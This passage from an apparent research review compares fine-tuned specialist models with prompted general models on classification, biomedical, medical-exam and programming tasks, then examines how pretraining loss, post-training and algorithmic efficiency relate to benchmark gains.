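The gap closes when the training data is better prepared. Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the facts in its prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set did about as well as prompting and in many cases better. The tuned model still benefits from in-context learning, but the inferences are drawn once, before training, instead of every time somebody asks a question. Neither method relied on scale alone in this experiment, since the prompted Gemini had also been instruction-tuned.

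Whether prompting or fine-tuning generalises better therefore depends on the kind of new case. Ghosh and colleagues found no difference between the two methods on grammars related to the one the model had learned, and both did well only on the most closely related grammar. Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuning was as good as prompting, or better, at avoiding a shortcut. Prompting is better at drawing consequences from newly supplied facts, unless the developer does the extra work.

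### How many labels a small tuned model needs

Companies often choose between prompting a large general model and labelling some data to tune a small one, and rarely between prompting and tuning the same model. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) examines how many labelled examples the small model needs to outperform the large one.

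A general model's zero-shot score doesn't depend on labels, and its few-shot score soon stops rising as labels are added. A fine-tuned model starts lower but improves with more labels, and the break-even point is the number of labels at which it passes the general model. Pecher and colleagues tuned BERT and RoBERTa models on growing samples from eight datasets and compared them with prompted models, including GPT-4o mini, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table gives the break-even point against the best prompted model on each dataset.

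| Task | Categories | Labels needed to beat zero-shot | Labels needed to beat few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of a request (SNIPS) | 7 | 30 | 50 |
| Encyclopedia topic (DBpedia) | 14 | 40 | 50 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 6 | 30 | 250 |
| News topic (AG News) | 4 | 40 | 300 |
| Same meaning or not (MRPC) | 2 | 350 | 375 |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 2 | 350 | 500 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 2 | 4,250 | 5,000 |
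| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 2 | 350 | 9,000 |

The paper's best-known figure, an average of 100 labels, covers all the models in the study. In this table, a fine-tuned model needs a median of about 195 labels to overtake the strongest prompted model with zero-shot prompting, and 340 with few-shot prompting. The counts range from 50 to 9,000, so no average describes them very well. Mathur and colleagues estimated that each label costs 37 to 52 cents. At that price, overtaking few-shot prompting costs $111 to $156 for news topics and $3,330 to $4,680 for film reviews.

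Sorting items into several categories takes far fewer labels than making two-way judgements. This may be partly because categories often follow their makers' conventions, as Walmart's did, and a model can learn these from a few labels. Pretraining text, in contrast, contains many opinions about films.

These break-even points compare averages, but a single training run can score well below its average. Pecher and colleagues therefore also looked for the point at which the tuned model wins even when its score is one standard deviation below its average and the prompted model's is one above. For example, a tuned model that averages 82 with a standard deviation of 3 doesn't meet this standard against a prompted model that averages 80 with a standard deviation of 2, because 79 is lower than 82. Meeting the standard typically took two to three times as many labels as breaking even on average.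 For film reviews it took 20,000. For intents, the tuned model never met it against few-shot prompting, even with all 15,000 labels.

Llama 3 kept up with the tuned models on the intent dataset but did much worse on others. Pecher and colleagues suspect that some of the public datasets were in the general models' training text, which could favour those models in these tests, but they could not check.

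The general models have improved a lot since then. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tuned members of the BERT family on four standard datasets, three of which are in the table above. The tuned models were competitive and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. But they were trained on 25,000 to 560,000 labeled examples each, so the result is weak evidence about what would work for a company with 500.

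A prompted general model slightly outscored fine-tuned ones in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, September 2026), contrary to the authors' expectation. The models sorted Reddit posts by the mental-health forum they came from (anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder or suicidal thoughts). Claude Sonnet 5, given no examples, scored an F1 of 0.846 on the anxiety posts. MentalBERT, a 110-million-parameter model pretrained on mental-health text, scored 0.831 after fine-tuning on about 29,600 posts. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on about 10,000 posts scored 0.812, and GPT-5.6 Luna, also without examples, scored 0.806.

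A 1.5-point lead is small, and a tuned model elsewhere may have done better. Huynh and Pham cite Kermani and colleagues (2025), who got 0.86 from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 tuned on the same collection and 0.74 from the same model zero-shot. Still, the direction is clear. In the 2024 study *Mental-LLM*, which covered related tasks such as detecting stress and depression, small tuned models beat the best GPT-4 prompt by 4.8 points.

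The tuned scores were also more fragile. About 69% of the anxiety posts contain the word "anxiety" or a variant. When Huynh and Pham deleted the names of the conditions from the posts, scores fell by 8.6 to 25.4 points. The tuned Qwen model lost the most, even more than a simple word-counting classifier, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least. They didn't run Claude Sonnet 5 on the altered posts. It matters most that such a tool finds people who haven't yet put a name to their anxiety, so on this evidence the prompted models are better suited to the job than their original scores suggest. However, their makers had post-trained them heavily, so their performance can't be credited to scale alone.

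### Extraction and question answering in biomedicine

Text classification is a narrow test, and results on a broader one depend on the kind of task. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models on 12 biomedical datasets. It compared their scores with the best published scores of small models from the BERT and BART families, each tuned for its dataset. The tuned models averaged 0.65, and GPT-4 averaged 0.49 with five examples in its prompt. The table shows six of the datasets, with F1 scores for the first four and accuracy for the last two.

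| Dataset | Small model, tuned | Best prompted GPT model | Llama 2 (13 billion), tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names of chemicals | 0.950 | 0.833 | 0.915 |
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 0.734 | 0.376 | 0.461 |
| Interactions between drugs | 0.792 | 0.331 | 0.622 |
| Topics of Covid papers | 0.892 | 0.618 | 0.573 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 0.420 | 0.765 | 0.446 |
| Questions about research abstracts | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.804 |

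The prompted models do much worse than the tuned ones at extraction. The annotators decided what counts as a relation between a chemical and a protein, and five examples are not enough to convey their criteria. Medical exam questions instead require knowledge and reasoning, and a small tuned model has little of either. The MedQA comparison is also slightly unfair to the tuned model, which was trained on questions with four options and tested on questions with five. The tuned Llama 2 beat GPT-4 on questions about research abstracts, which come with the relevant text.

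The fine-tuned models scored higher on word overlap with a reference text when summarizing and simplifying. These scores often differ from human readers' ratings, and Chen and colleagues judged GPT-4's summaries competitive in accuracy and readability when professionals read them.

GPT-4's advantage on exam questions can't be attributed to scale alone either, because OpenAI had post-trained it. Medicine has a longer record of testing general models against strong specialist systems.

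### Medical exams

The four-option version of MedQA has 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on it, and Med-PaLM 2, a version of Google's newer PaLM 2 tuned on medical material, scored 86.5%. GPT-4, which had no special medical training, scored 81.4% with five fixed examples in its prompt.

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, then raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% by changing only the prompting. Their method, Medprompt, works as follows:

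1. GPT-4 writes a step-by-step explanation for every question in the labelled training set. The testers discard any explanation that ends in the wrong answer.
2. For each test question, a search finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with their explanations.
3. GPT-4 reasons its way to an answer five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

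On MedQA, the written reasoning added 3.4 points, while examples in the prompt and voting over shuffled options added 2.2 each. With the same simple setup, GPT-4 scored 86.9% using its own explanations and 83.8% using those that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2. To check that they hadn't fitted their prompts to the tests, the team set aside a fifth of each dataset until the end. GPT-4 scored 91.3% on that part and 90.6% on the rest.

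The result refuted the common assumption that only specialist training could produce top scores in medicine. But GPT-4 relied on more than the original few-shot idea included. With a plain five-shot prompt it scored 5 points below Med-PaLM 2, and it overtook Med-PaLM 2 only with written reasoning and repeated attempts, both of which use more compute at inference. Medprompt could also draw on the entire labelled training set. By the standard that Perez and colleagues proposed for few-shot claims, it is therefore another way of using a full training set, without changing the model's weights. No one tested a medically tuned GPT-4, so Medprompt's win may reflect a stronger underlying model as much as a better method.

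In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. Given only the question, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA, compared with 91.1% for Google's Med-Gemini, which was tuned on medical data and could search the web. On a Japanese licensing exam held after o1-preview's training data ended, o1-preview scored 98.2% and GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 92.7%, so leaked questions don't explain the gain. GPT-4 with Medprompt still led by two points on one set of clinical-knowledge questions.

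On MedQA, o1-preview did worse with five examples in the prompt than with none, and it beat the specialist models without any labels from the task. Its improvement came from reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so the result is evidence for general training rather than for scale alone.

In results from 2026, general models mostly extended their lead. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark designed to avoid leaked questions, GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, while the best specialised medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%. Specialised training still helped small models. Google's 27-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash.

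The exception is a study of doctors' real questions, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), in which experts preferred OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenEvidence's lead was widest on the quality of its sources and much narrower on accuracy. A system can therefore be better for the job because it finds and cites the right literature, whether or not its model was tuned. The preference was much stronger among experts who already used OpenEvidence, who may have favored it because it was familiar.

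### The programming olympiad

OpenAI's report *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) directly compares general reasoning models with a specialised one on programming contests. The general models are o1 and an early version of its successor, o3. The specialised model, o1-ioi, is o1 with further reinforcement learning on programming problems, which OpenAI prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI).

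At the olympiad, contestants solve six problems and may submit up to 50 programs for each. OpenAI's system for o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike on test inputs, and ranked the groups. It scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the human field. Choosing the 50 submissions at random would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The specialised model could already write many of the right programs, but the selection method failed to pick them out.

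OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems under the same limit of 50 submissions, and it scored 395.64. The engineers generated about 1,000 attempts per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to check a fast program by writing a slow, simple one and comparing their outputs, though nobody had designed a checking procedure for it. On the contest site CodeForces, o3 was rated 2,724, against 2,214 for o1-ioi with its full selection system and 1,673 for o1.

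OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning can replace hand-built strategies. The results support that, but they compare a specialised older model with a newer one that had much more training compute. Specialisation did help o1, whose rating rose by more than 500 points with further training on programming and the selection system. A specialised o3 might have beaten o3 by a similar margin. "General" is also a loose description of a model trained on problems with checkable answers, since programming is one of the easiest subjects in which to create such problems.

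Hand-built selection is also still in use. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that took OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b to gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad. Like the system around o1-ioi, it generates large numbers of programs, groups them by behaviour and ranks the groups. A specialised procedure at the time of use can still compensate for a weaker general model.

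### Who wins, by kind of task

Only a few of these experiments test scale alone, because almost every general model that beat a specialist had been post-trained, and those with the largest wins also reasoned at length. In the experiments with little or no post-training, tuning usually won or tied when both methods had the same number of labeled examples, but prompting won when there were many categories. The label counts from Pecher and colleagues date from 2024, and stronger general models should raise them.

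| Kind of task | Stronger side | Labels | What the general model had beyond pretraining | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting texts into 4 to 14 categories | Small tuned model | 30–40 to beat zero-shot, 50–300 to beat few-shot | Post-training | Pecher and colleagues |
| Two-way judgements on sentiment, grammar or meaning | Small tuned model, given enough labels | 350 to beat zero-shot, 375–9,000 to beat few-shot | Post-training | Pecher and colleagues |
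| Yes/no questions about a passage | Small tuned model, given enough labels | 4,250 to beat zero-shot, 5,000 to beat few-shot | Post-training | Pecher and colleagues |
| Avoiding a shortcut in sentence inference, same model | Tuned from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, a tie at 30 billion | 16 on each side | Nothing | Mosbach and colleagues |
| Sorting into 151 categories, same model | Prompted | Equal on both sides, at every count tested | Training for a longer window | Bertsch and colleagues |
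| Finding posts about anxiety | Claude Sonnet 5, narrowly | None, against about 29,600 | Post-training | Huynh and Pham |
| Extracting biomedical names and relations | Small tuned model, by a wide margin | Full training sets, against at most five examples | Post-training | Chen and colleagues |
| Drawing consequences from new facts | Prompted, unless the training data spells them out | The same facts on both sides | Post-training | Lampinen and colleagues |
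| Medical exam questions | General model | None for o1-preview, the full training set for Medprompt | Post-training and long reasoning | Nori and colleagues |
| Doctors' questions at work | Specialist tool | Not comparable | Post-training | *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* |
| Programming olympiad | Newer general model | No examples in the prompt | Reinforcement learning, long reasoning and about 1,000 attempts per problem | *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* |

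## Does lower pretraining loss predict better benchmark scores?

Wins by post-trained general models don't show how much pretraining contributes. Supporters of scale argue that more pretraining lowers the loss and that a lower loss improves results on tasks. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 support the first claim over a wide range of sizes. The second is harder to check because companies have rarely published the loss of their base models.

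The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues support the second step, but their models were far smaller than commercial ones. OpenAI published loss figures for its base models on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic replied with its own curve on 4 December. Outsiders can now compare loss with ability in leading models.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a fixed set of code from its codebase that it had kept out of training. Two news summaries, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), give the main values from Pachocki's essay. The middle column of the table is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

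| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the actual next token | What OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | A run of groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities that nobody can yet name |

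Small differences in loss compound over long texts. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token makes the correct version of a 100-token piece of code about three million times more probable (e¹⁵).

The mathematical results are the strongest of these pairings because OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year before the solutions came, so it didn't pick the test after seeing which ability had emerged. According to 虎嗅网, solutions began to appear one after another in OpenAI's Slack threads once the loss reached about 0.76. However, OpenAI tested complete systems, and their post-training and long reasoning also improved over that year.

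One wrong step spoils a proof, so a steady fall in loss can produce a sudden run of solutions. Exact-match scoring can make an ability seem to appear suddenly for the same reason. Forecasting the jump would require knowing how the reliability of each step depends on loss, and nobody knows this.

OpenAI has also published a score that rose while the loss was falling quickly. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March 2026 and 46% in October. This fits the claim that lower loss predicts better scores, but OpenAI also changed its post-training and tools in those months. Separately, the company's researchers found that as pretraining loss fell, models got better at complex reasoning without writing any of it down, so longer written reasoning can't explain that improvement.

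### METR's analysis

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own analysis two days after OpenAI's essay. Cotra, Denain and a third colleague plotted the 13 base models by release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take over three years at the earlier rate and between five and six months at the later one.

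The METR team called the acceleration "very striking" and discussed what further data would help interpret it. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, so the steeper line doesn't depend on it. But the line covers only about nine months of releases, and a few models can change its slope a good deal.

The cause of the change matters for the case for scale. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that METR overlooked the most ordinary explanation for it. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra followed soon after, which left time for one or more larger training runs. If so, the curve shows a delay followed by catching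 up, and the steep slope might not last.

Others give AI more of the credit. Some OpenAI researchers said that key ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining came out of discussions with Codex, the company's coding agent. If this help keeps growing, the fast decline could continue. Both explanations could be true, and the published points aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

It is unclear from either explanation how much of the fall came from scale. Under the 2020 power law, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 with the same method and text would take about 37 times as much compute, though this is a rough guide for code because the law describes web text. Better methods can replace some of that compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations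 to train, and many took far fewer. He thinks people tend to overestimate how much compute this training used.

### Doubts about the measurement

The philosopher Toby Ord points out that OpenAI measured loss on code, and developers have been training newer models with more emphasis on code, so a model could predict OpenAI's codebase better without improving much at anything else. Ord also worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. In a small sample, a few unusual files can shift a model's average, although they shift it for every model tested on the same files.

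The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could make the newer model's loss per token look too high. A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer tokens, so each token carries more of the total loss. If two models both have a total loss of 90 on a file, and the old tokenizer splits it into 100 tokens while the new one splits it into 95, the loss per token is 0.90 for the old model and about 0.95 for the new one. Without a correction, this would hide progress, so part of the flat stretch after GPT-4 may not be real. It couldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI later switched to a tokenizer that produces more tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem.

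*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes: perplexity is hard to compare across companies, is far removed from practical tests of what a model can do, misses advances outside pretraining, and has an unknown floor. Nobody knows the value of that floor, E in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, for OpenAI's code. If it is 0.50, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the loss that could be removed. If it is 0.70, the fall removed 71%, leaving little to gain.

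Larsen and colleagues describe a model that could be extremely capable despite having infinite loss. It never writes the letter Z, so it gives zero probability to every token containing that letter, and the logarithm of zero makes its loss infinite. No company has an obvious reason to build such a model unless it wants to evade a limit on loss. But the example shows that the connection between loss and ability is an empirical regularity that depends on developers training their models in normal ways.

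Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss is more serious. A curve that predicts general improvement is useful even if it doesn't predict particular abilities. But to test OpenAI's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 properly, someone would have to choose a benchmark now and write down the score expected at 0.70.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To compare loss with ability across models, researchers need a single measure of ability. Many have used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from results on many benchmarks. A plain average wouldn't work, because few models have taken the same tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch AI borrows a method from school testing, called item response theory, which treats a model's score on a benchmark as a function of the model's capability C and the benchmark's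 difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The slope a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce all the known scores. It can therefore place a model on the scale even if the model has no scores on most of the benchmarks.

On a benchmark with an invented slope a of 0.1 and a difficulty of 138, GPT-4o, with an ECI of 127, would score 25%, and o3, with an ECI of 149, would score 75%. A gap of 22 ECI points is therefore large. On a very easy or very hard benchmark, the two models would score almost the same.

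ECI has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks, including leaked questions. Many of the benchmark questions have answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on that kind of problem. ECI may therefore show larger gains from reinforcement learning than a broader measure of usefulness would.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to relying on it alone. He published Anthropic's curve and compared the losses with capability scores. The table shows the figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which labels the scores AECI, Anthropic's version of the index.

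| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with no meaningful difference in loss, which is the clearest evidence against predicting scores from loss alone. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic similarly gained 10 points across its three Sonnet models. These models had almost the same loss, so the table can't show that lowering it has no effect on scores. GPT-4.5, with a lower loss of about 0.876, scored 137, which was 10 points more than GPT-4o but 12 fewer than o3.

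Supporters of scaling expect lower pretraining loss to give higher scores if later training is the same. In the chess experiments, which kept later training the same, models with lower loss did score higher, and supporters can treat this as confirmation. The evidence from commercial models is weaker because companies change many things at once.

Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a capability score clearly above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Loss and score improved together, but this doesn't show how much of the increase in score is due to the lower loss. The model's loss also can't be compared directly with the losses of OpenAI's models, because each company measures loss on its own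 code. Only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

Another way to compare loss and ability is to look at when each changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several types of curve to scores from 2023 onwards and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. On three of its four measures, including ECI, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

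In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist analyzed the trend in ECI by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company had only one such speedup.

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved around the time its scores sped up. When its loss began to fall seven times as fast, in February 2026, its scores did not speed up again, at least on nostalgebraist's reading of sparse and noisy data. On this evidence, how fast loss falls is a poor guide to how fast scores rise. One possible reason is that gains from reinforcement learning slowed just as pretraining improved, which kept scores on trend, but nobody has published the data needed to check this.

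### Ivanov's regression

OpenAI and Anthropic each compared a handful of their own models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used open-weight models instead, whose weights anyone can download. That made it possible to measure every base model's loss on the same text. Ivanov wanted to know how much models improve over time when their loss stays the same. The analysis has five steps:

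1. Collect every reasoning model that has both an ECI score and a public base model. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine. The other 19 range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026.
2. Measure the log-perplexity of each base model on nine datasets, grouped into three mixes of web text, code and miscellaneous text. All the text is newer than the models' training data, so no model can have memorised it. Adjust the results so that they don't depend on the tokenizer.
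3. Fit a linear formula to the 19 models, where L is the base model's loss, t is the release date of the reasoning model in years, and k, b and c are fitted numbers: ECI = k + b × L + c × t
4. Work out how fast the best open-weight reasoning models have been improving overall. Epoch AI's method gives 13.3 ECI points a year (90% confidence interval 11.6 to 14.9). The same method had given Epoch AI 16.6 points a year for the frontier of all models.
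5. Divide c by that trend.

Ivanov estimates c, the yearly gain in ECI between open-weight models with the same pretraining loss, at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% of the 13.3 points per year gained by the best open-weight models, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

If two reasoning models have base models with the same loss, but one was released in January 2025 and the other in July 2026, the formula predicts that the later one will score about 10 points higher. That equals the gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The best open-weight models gained about 20 points over the same 18 months, and the remaining 10 points are associated with lower loss.

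Loss and release date together explain 90% of the variation in ECI among the 19 models (R² = 0.90). This strongly supports the claim that loss predicts scores, but the sample includes models of 8 billion parameters and models more than 100 times as large, which almost any measure of pretraining would separate. The high R² doesn't show that the formula can do the harder task of distinguishing two leading models with similar losses.

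Ivanov's results also answer part of Ord's objection. Losses on web text, code and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, and the 52% figure hardly changed with the mix of these texts. Losses on individual datasets were sometimes less correlated, which is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's curve, since it comes from a single source of code. Small changes to the method barely affected the 52% figure. Larger ones, such as using models from only one developer, moved it more, but 52% stayed within the error bars every time.

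The number c covers everything that improved over time apart from the measured loss. Better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are probably the main contributors, but leaked benchmark questions would also raise c, as would pretraining text that teaches useful skills without lowering the loss on Ivanov's nine datasets. A developer that is good at pretraining is probably good at post-training as well, so some gains from post-training may be counted as effects of lower loss. Newer models also tend to have lower loss, which makes it harder to separate the effects of loss and date with only 19 models.

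### What the regression can show about closed models

Ivanov is unsure whether the 52% applies to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the share can be much higher. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, so the 22-point gain between them, at almost equal loss, is about 24 points a year, more than three times Ivanov's 6.9.

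Much of that difference comes from the choice of models. All 19 of Ivanov's models were reasoning models and GPT-4o was not, so the regression leaves out the one-off jump that Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived. Among reasoning models, o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1 within a year of o1's release, almost what Ivanov's formula gives for a full year. These comparisons are approximate because OpenAI's scores are on Anthropic's version of the index.

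The share could equally be lower for the newest closed models. OpenAI's loss has been falling quickly since February 2026, and if a lower loss raises scores as much as it does among open-weight models, pretraining should account for more of the recent progress than it did in 2024. But the linear formula may not hold for the leading closed models, because their losses may be lower than those of Ivanov's models and a linear fit can fail outside the range of its data.

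The estimate is also least reliable for predicting progress under a limit on pretraining loss, which is the question that prompted it. If companies agreed to such a limit, as Pachocki has proposed, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning and reasoning. Ivanov's models come from a period when developers could improve everything at once, so improvement at fixed loss might be faster under a limit than it was in the past.

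Outsiders can't repeat the regression on closed models because they can't run the base models. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing all the leading companies' base models. Companies could then publish each base model's loss on that dataset, and anyone could fit Ivanov's formula to those losses and the finished models' ECI scores.

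## How much of the progress on hard benchmarks is due to scale?

Ivanov's regression links about half of the recent gains among open-weight reasoning models to lower pretraining loss. Better text and training methods also lower the loss, so scale can't explain all of that half. A full account has to separate five sources of gain: pretraining compute (the only one that counts as scale alone), better data, better algorithms (the model's design and the procedure that adjusts its weights), post-training and inference compute.

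### Effective compute

Researchers compare the first three sources by expressing better data and better algorithms as amounts of compute. Suppose an old recipe needs 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10²⁴. The new recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with it is worth 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old one:

effective compute = physical compute × compute-equivalent gain

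Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so each factor's share of the growth has to be calculated with logarithms. If a developer uses ten times the compute on a recipe that is four times as efficient, effective compute rises 40-fold, and physical compute accounts for log 10 / log 40, or 62%, of the rise.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the gain from better algorithms using the losses of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text collections. They used Hoffmann's formula but replaced the number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D, with effective values that grow by a fixed percentage each year. Because compute is roughly 6ND, the two growth rates add. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months,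 since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. Their actual estimate of the doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3.

At that pace, algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it accounts for 58% of the combined gain on a log scale.

Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the improvements to an older model one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one lowers the predicted loss. More parameters and more text accounted for 59% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network (the kind of model that Transformers replaced) to a 2016 one, 81% from the 2012 network to GPT-3, and 93% from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. Scale's share grew because model size and training text increased faster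 than algorithms improved.

These figures measure next-token prediction on small text collections and exclude post-training. They also count gains from better data as algorithmic progress, because the method cannot separate the two. Ho and colleagues point out that nobody has directly observed a 22,000-fold gain, and that some innovations may do little for small models.

### Gains that appear only at scale

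Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut compute by less than half. Multiplying the individual savings gave a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017. Including published estimates for changes they did not test raised the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

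They then made the models larger and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to a typical 2023 budget, about 10²² FLOP, gave a 352-fold advantage. Switching from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute to Hoffmann's multiplied this by 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The Transformer and the new rule, which both help more as budgets grow, account for 88% of that total on a log scale.

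That is a long extrapolation from models of at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's curve would change the result substantially. But if it is roughly right, most algorithmic progress was available only to developers with large budgets. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the Gundlach estimate of progress is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years.

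The measured rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the baseline. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the model for each token. Successive models of this type appear to get 63% more efficient every year as their budgets grow when compared with an LSTM, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the annual improvement over that baseline is zero.

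Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this distortion is small in practice, because companies probably compare each year's recipe with the previous year's, and compute budgets don't grow enough in one year to inflate the result much. But it is a serious problem for estimates that span a decade. If a design reduces the compute needed by 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of four at 10²⁵ (Davidson's invented numbers), most of the larger saving requires both the design and the larger budget, so it can't be credited to either alone.

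### Better text or better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments to separate the effects of data and algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public text collection. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to recognise useful text. They then trained models using combinations of these recipes and collections, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

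The models could not be compared by loss because they had learned from different text, so the comparison used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data raised scores as much as 12.0 times more compute would have, and better recipes as much as 3.7 times more. The two gains hardly interacted. A formula that adds one effect for the data and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores.

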